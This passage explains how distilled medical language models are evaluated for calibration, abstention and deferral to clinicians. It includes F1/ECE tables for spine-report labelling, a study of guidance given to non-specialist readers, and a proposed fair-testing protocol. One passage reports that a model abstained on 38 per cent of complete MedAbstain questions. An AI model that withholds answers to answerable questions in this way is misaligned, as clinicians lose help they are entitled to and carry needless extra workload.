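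The main test used reports on scans of the lower spine. Only about 5 per cent of the labels were positive, so a system that always predicted "no disorder" would be about 95 per cent accurate without detecting any disorders. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining the share of detected disorders that are real with the share of real disorders that the system detects.

| Model | F1, stated probability | ECE, stated probability | F1, hidden-state classifier | ECE, hidden-state classifier |
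|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B before training | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 70B teacher | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 13B after training | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The student outperformed its teacher, probably because the researchers had removed many of the teacher's mistakes from the training data. The student needed 6 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 32 and generated an answer in about 8 per cent of the teacher's time. But distillation did not improve the calibration of its stated probabilities, whose expected calibration error stayed at about 0.27. The hidden-state classifier, trained separately on labelled cases, gave much better confidence estimates.

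The student's low ECE is partly due to the many easy negative cases. Ordinary ECE gives most of the weight to the lowest-probability bin, which contains nearly all the labels. Strong and colleagues therefore proposed a version that divides 30 per cent of the weight equally among the ten bins. On that measure, the student's error was 0.08 instead of 0.01. A medical question-answering system could have the same problem if most of its calibration questions were easy.

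To test the guidance, the researchers gave 20 people the 30 test cases the system was least certain about. The participants had biomedical backgrounds but were not spine specialists. Each first made a prediction without help, then saw the guidance only if that prediction differed from the model's, and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than either they or the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their minds when the model was right than when it was wrong.

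This is encouraging evidence that a model can be useful on cases it isn't sure about, but the study has two weaknesses. Participants read the model's reasons at the same time as they learned that it disagreed with them, so the study can't separate the two effects. And when a participant and the model made the same mistake, the participant got no guidance. Specialists might also gain less, since they would need less help with the reports.

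In this test, a person had to review only 30 of 540 predictions, but the full set came from just 30 reports with 18 labels each. A hospital with more varied reports might have to defer a larger share of predictions. A medical question may also take a clinician longer than one yes-or-no judgement about a report, particularly if the clinician has to open the patient's record.

### Seeking more information or checking again

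When a detail is missing, a system can ask for it. KnowGuard, for example, looks for evidence or more information about the patient. The time this takes depends on where the answer comes from. A program can look up a recent kidney result in a record within seconds, a patient has to take time to reply, and a new blood test may delay treatment by a day.

Such a system also needs to recognise which questions lack information. In the MedAbstain test, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 38 per cent of the complete questions when given no examples. If each abstention led to a follow-up question, the system would ask for unnecessary details on more than a third of complete questions.

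Another option is to run a second, more resource-intensive check on the abstained items and leave the other answers unchanged. In a 2026 Microsoft study, this raised question-level accuracy from 82.9 to 92.5 per cent. Since the second check could change only the abstained items, they must have made up at least 9.6 per cent of all questions, and the check must have corrected at least 56 per cent of the original errors. The approach works only if the first stage abstains on questions it would get wrong and the second does not repeat its mistakes.

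In a hypothetical hospital, a student model receives 1,000 questions a week and abstains on 200. If a clinician needs five minutes for each abstention, the 200 take almost 17 hours. If a larger model tries those 200 first and answers 120 with enough confidence, the clinician has 80 left, which take less than seven hours. The hospital pays for 200 runs of the larger model instead of 1,000.

The second check also changes the error rate users see. If the student gets 3 per cent of its 800 answers wrong and the larger model gets 10 per cent of its 120 wrong, there are 36 errors in 920 answers, a combined selective risk of 3.9 per cent. A 3 per cent guarantee for the student would therefore not cover the whole system. The questions that reach the second check are harder than average, so engineers would have to calibrate its threshold on questions the student had abstained on, not on the full calibration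 set.

### How to test a medical student model fairly

A test of a distilled and regularised student on medical questions should use complete and incomplete questions, with clinicians' judgements of whether each incomplete one can still be answered. The answer key alone isn't enough. GPT-4.1 chose the option in the original key for 69 per cent of the incomplete MedQA questions in MedAbstain, which shows that a model can match the key without having the information that justified it. The results should include the following:

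- **Selective risk at fixed coverage.** If one student answers 40 per cent of the questions with 3 per cent errors and another answers 60 per cent with 5 per cent errors, it isn't clear which one is better at recognising its mistakes. The test should compare them at the same coverage, for example at 50, 70 and 90 per cent. It should include the teacher, the same student without regularisation, and a simple threshold on token probability. Otherwise, one can't tell whether the distillation or the regularisation contributed anything.
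- **Results by specialty.** Each specialty needs its own coverage and selective risk, along with the number of questions answered and the number of errors.
- **Wrongly withheld answers.** The test should record what the student would have answered each time it abstained. On complete questions, this shows how many correct answers the threshold withheld. On incomplete questions, an abstention that clinicians consider appropriate should count as correct even if the student's hidden answer happens to match the key.
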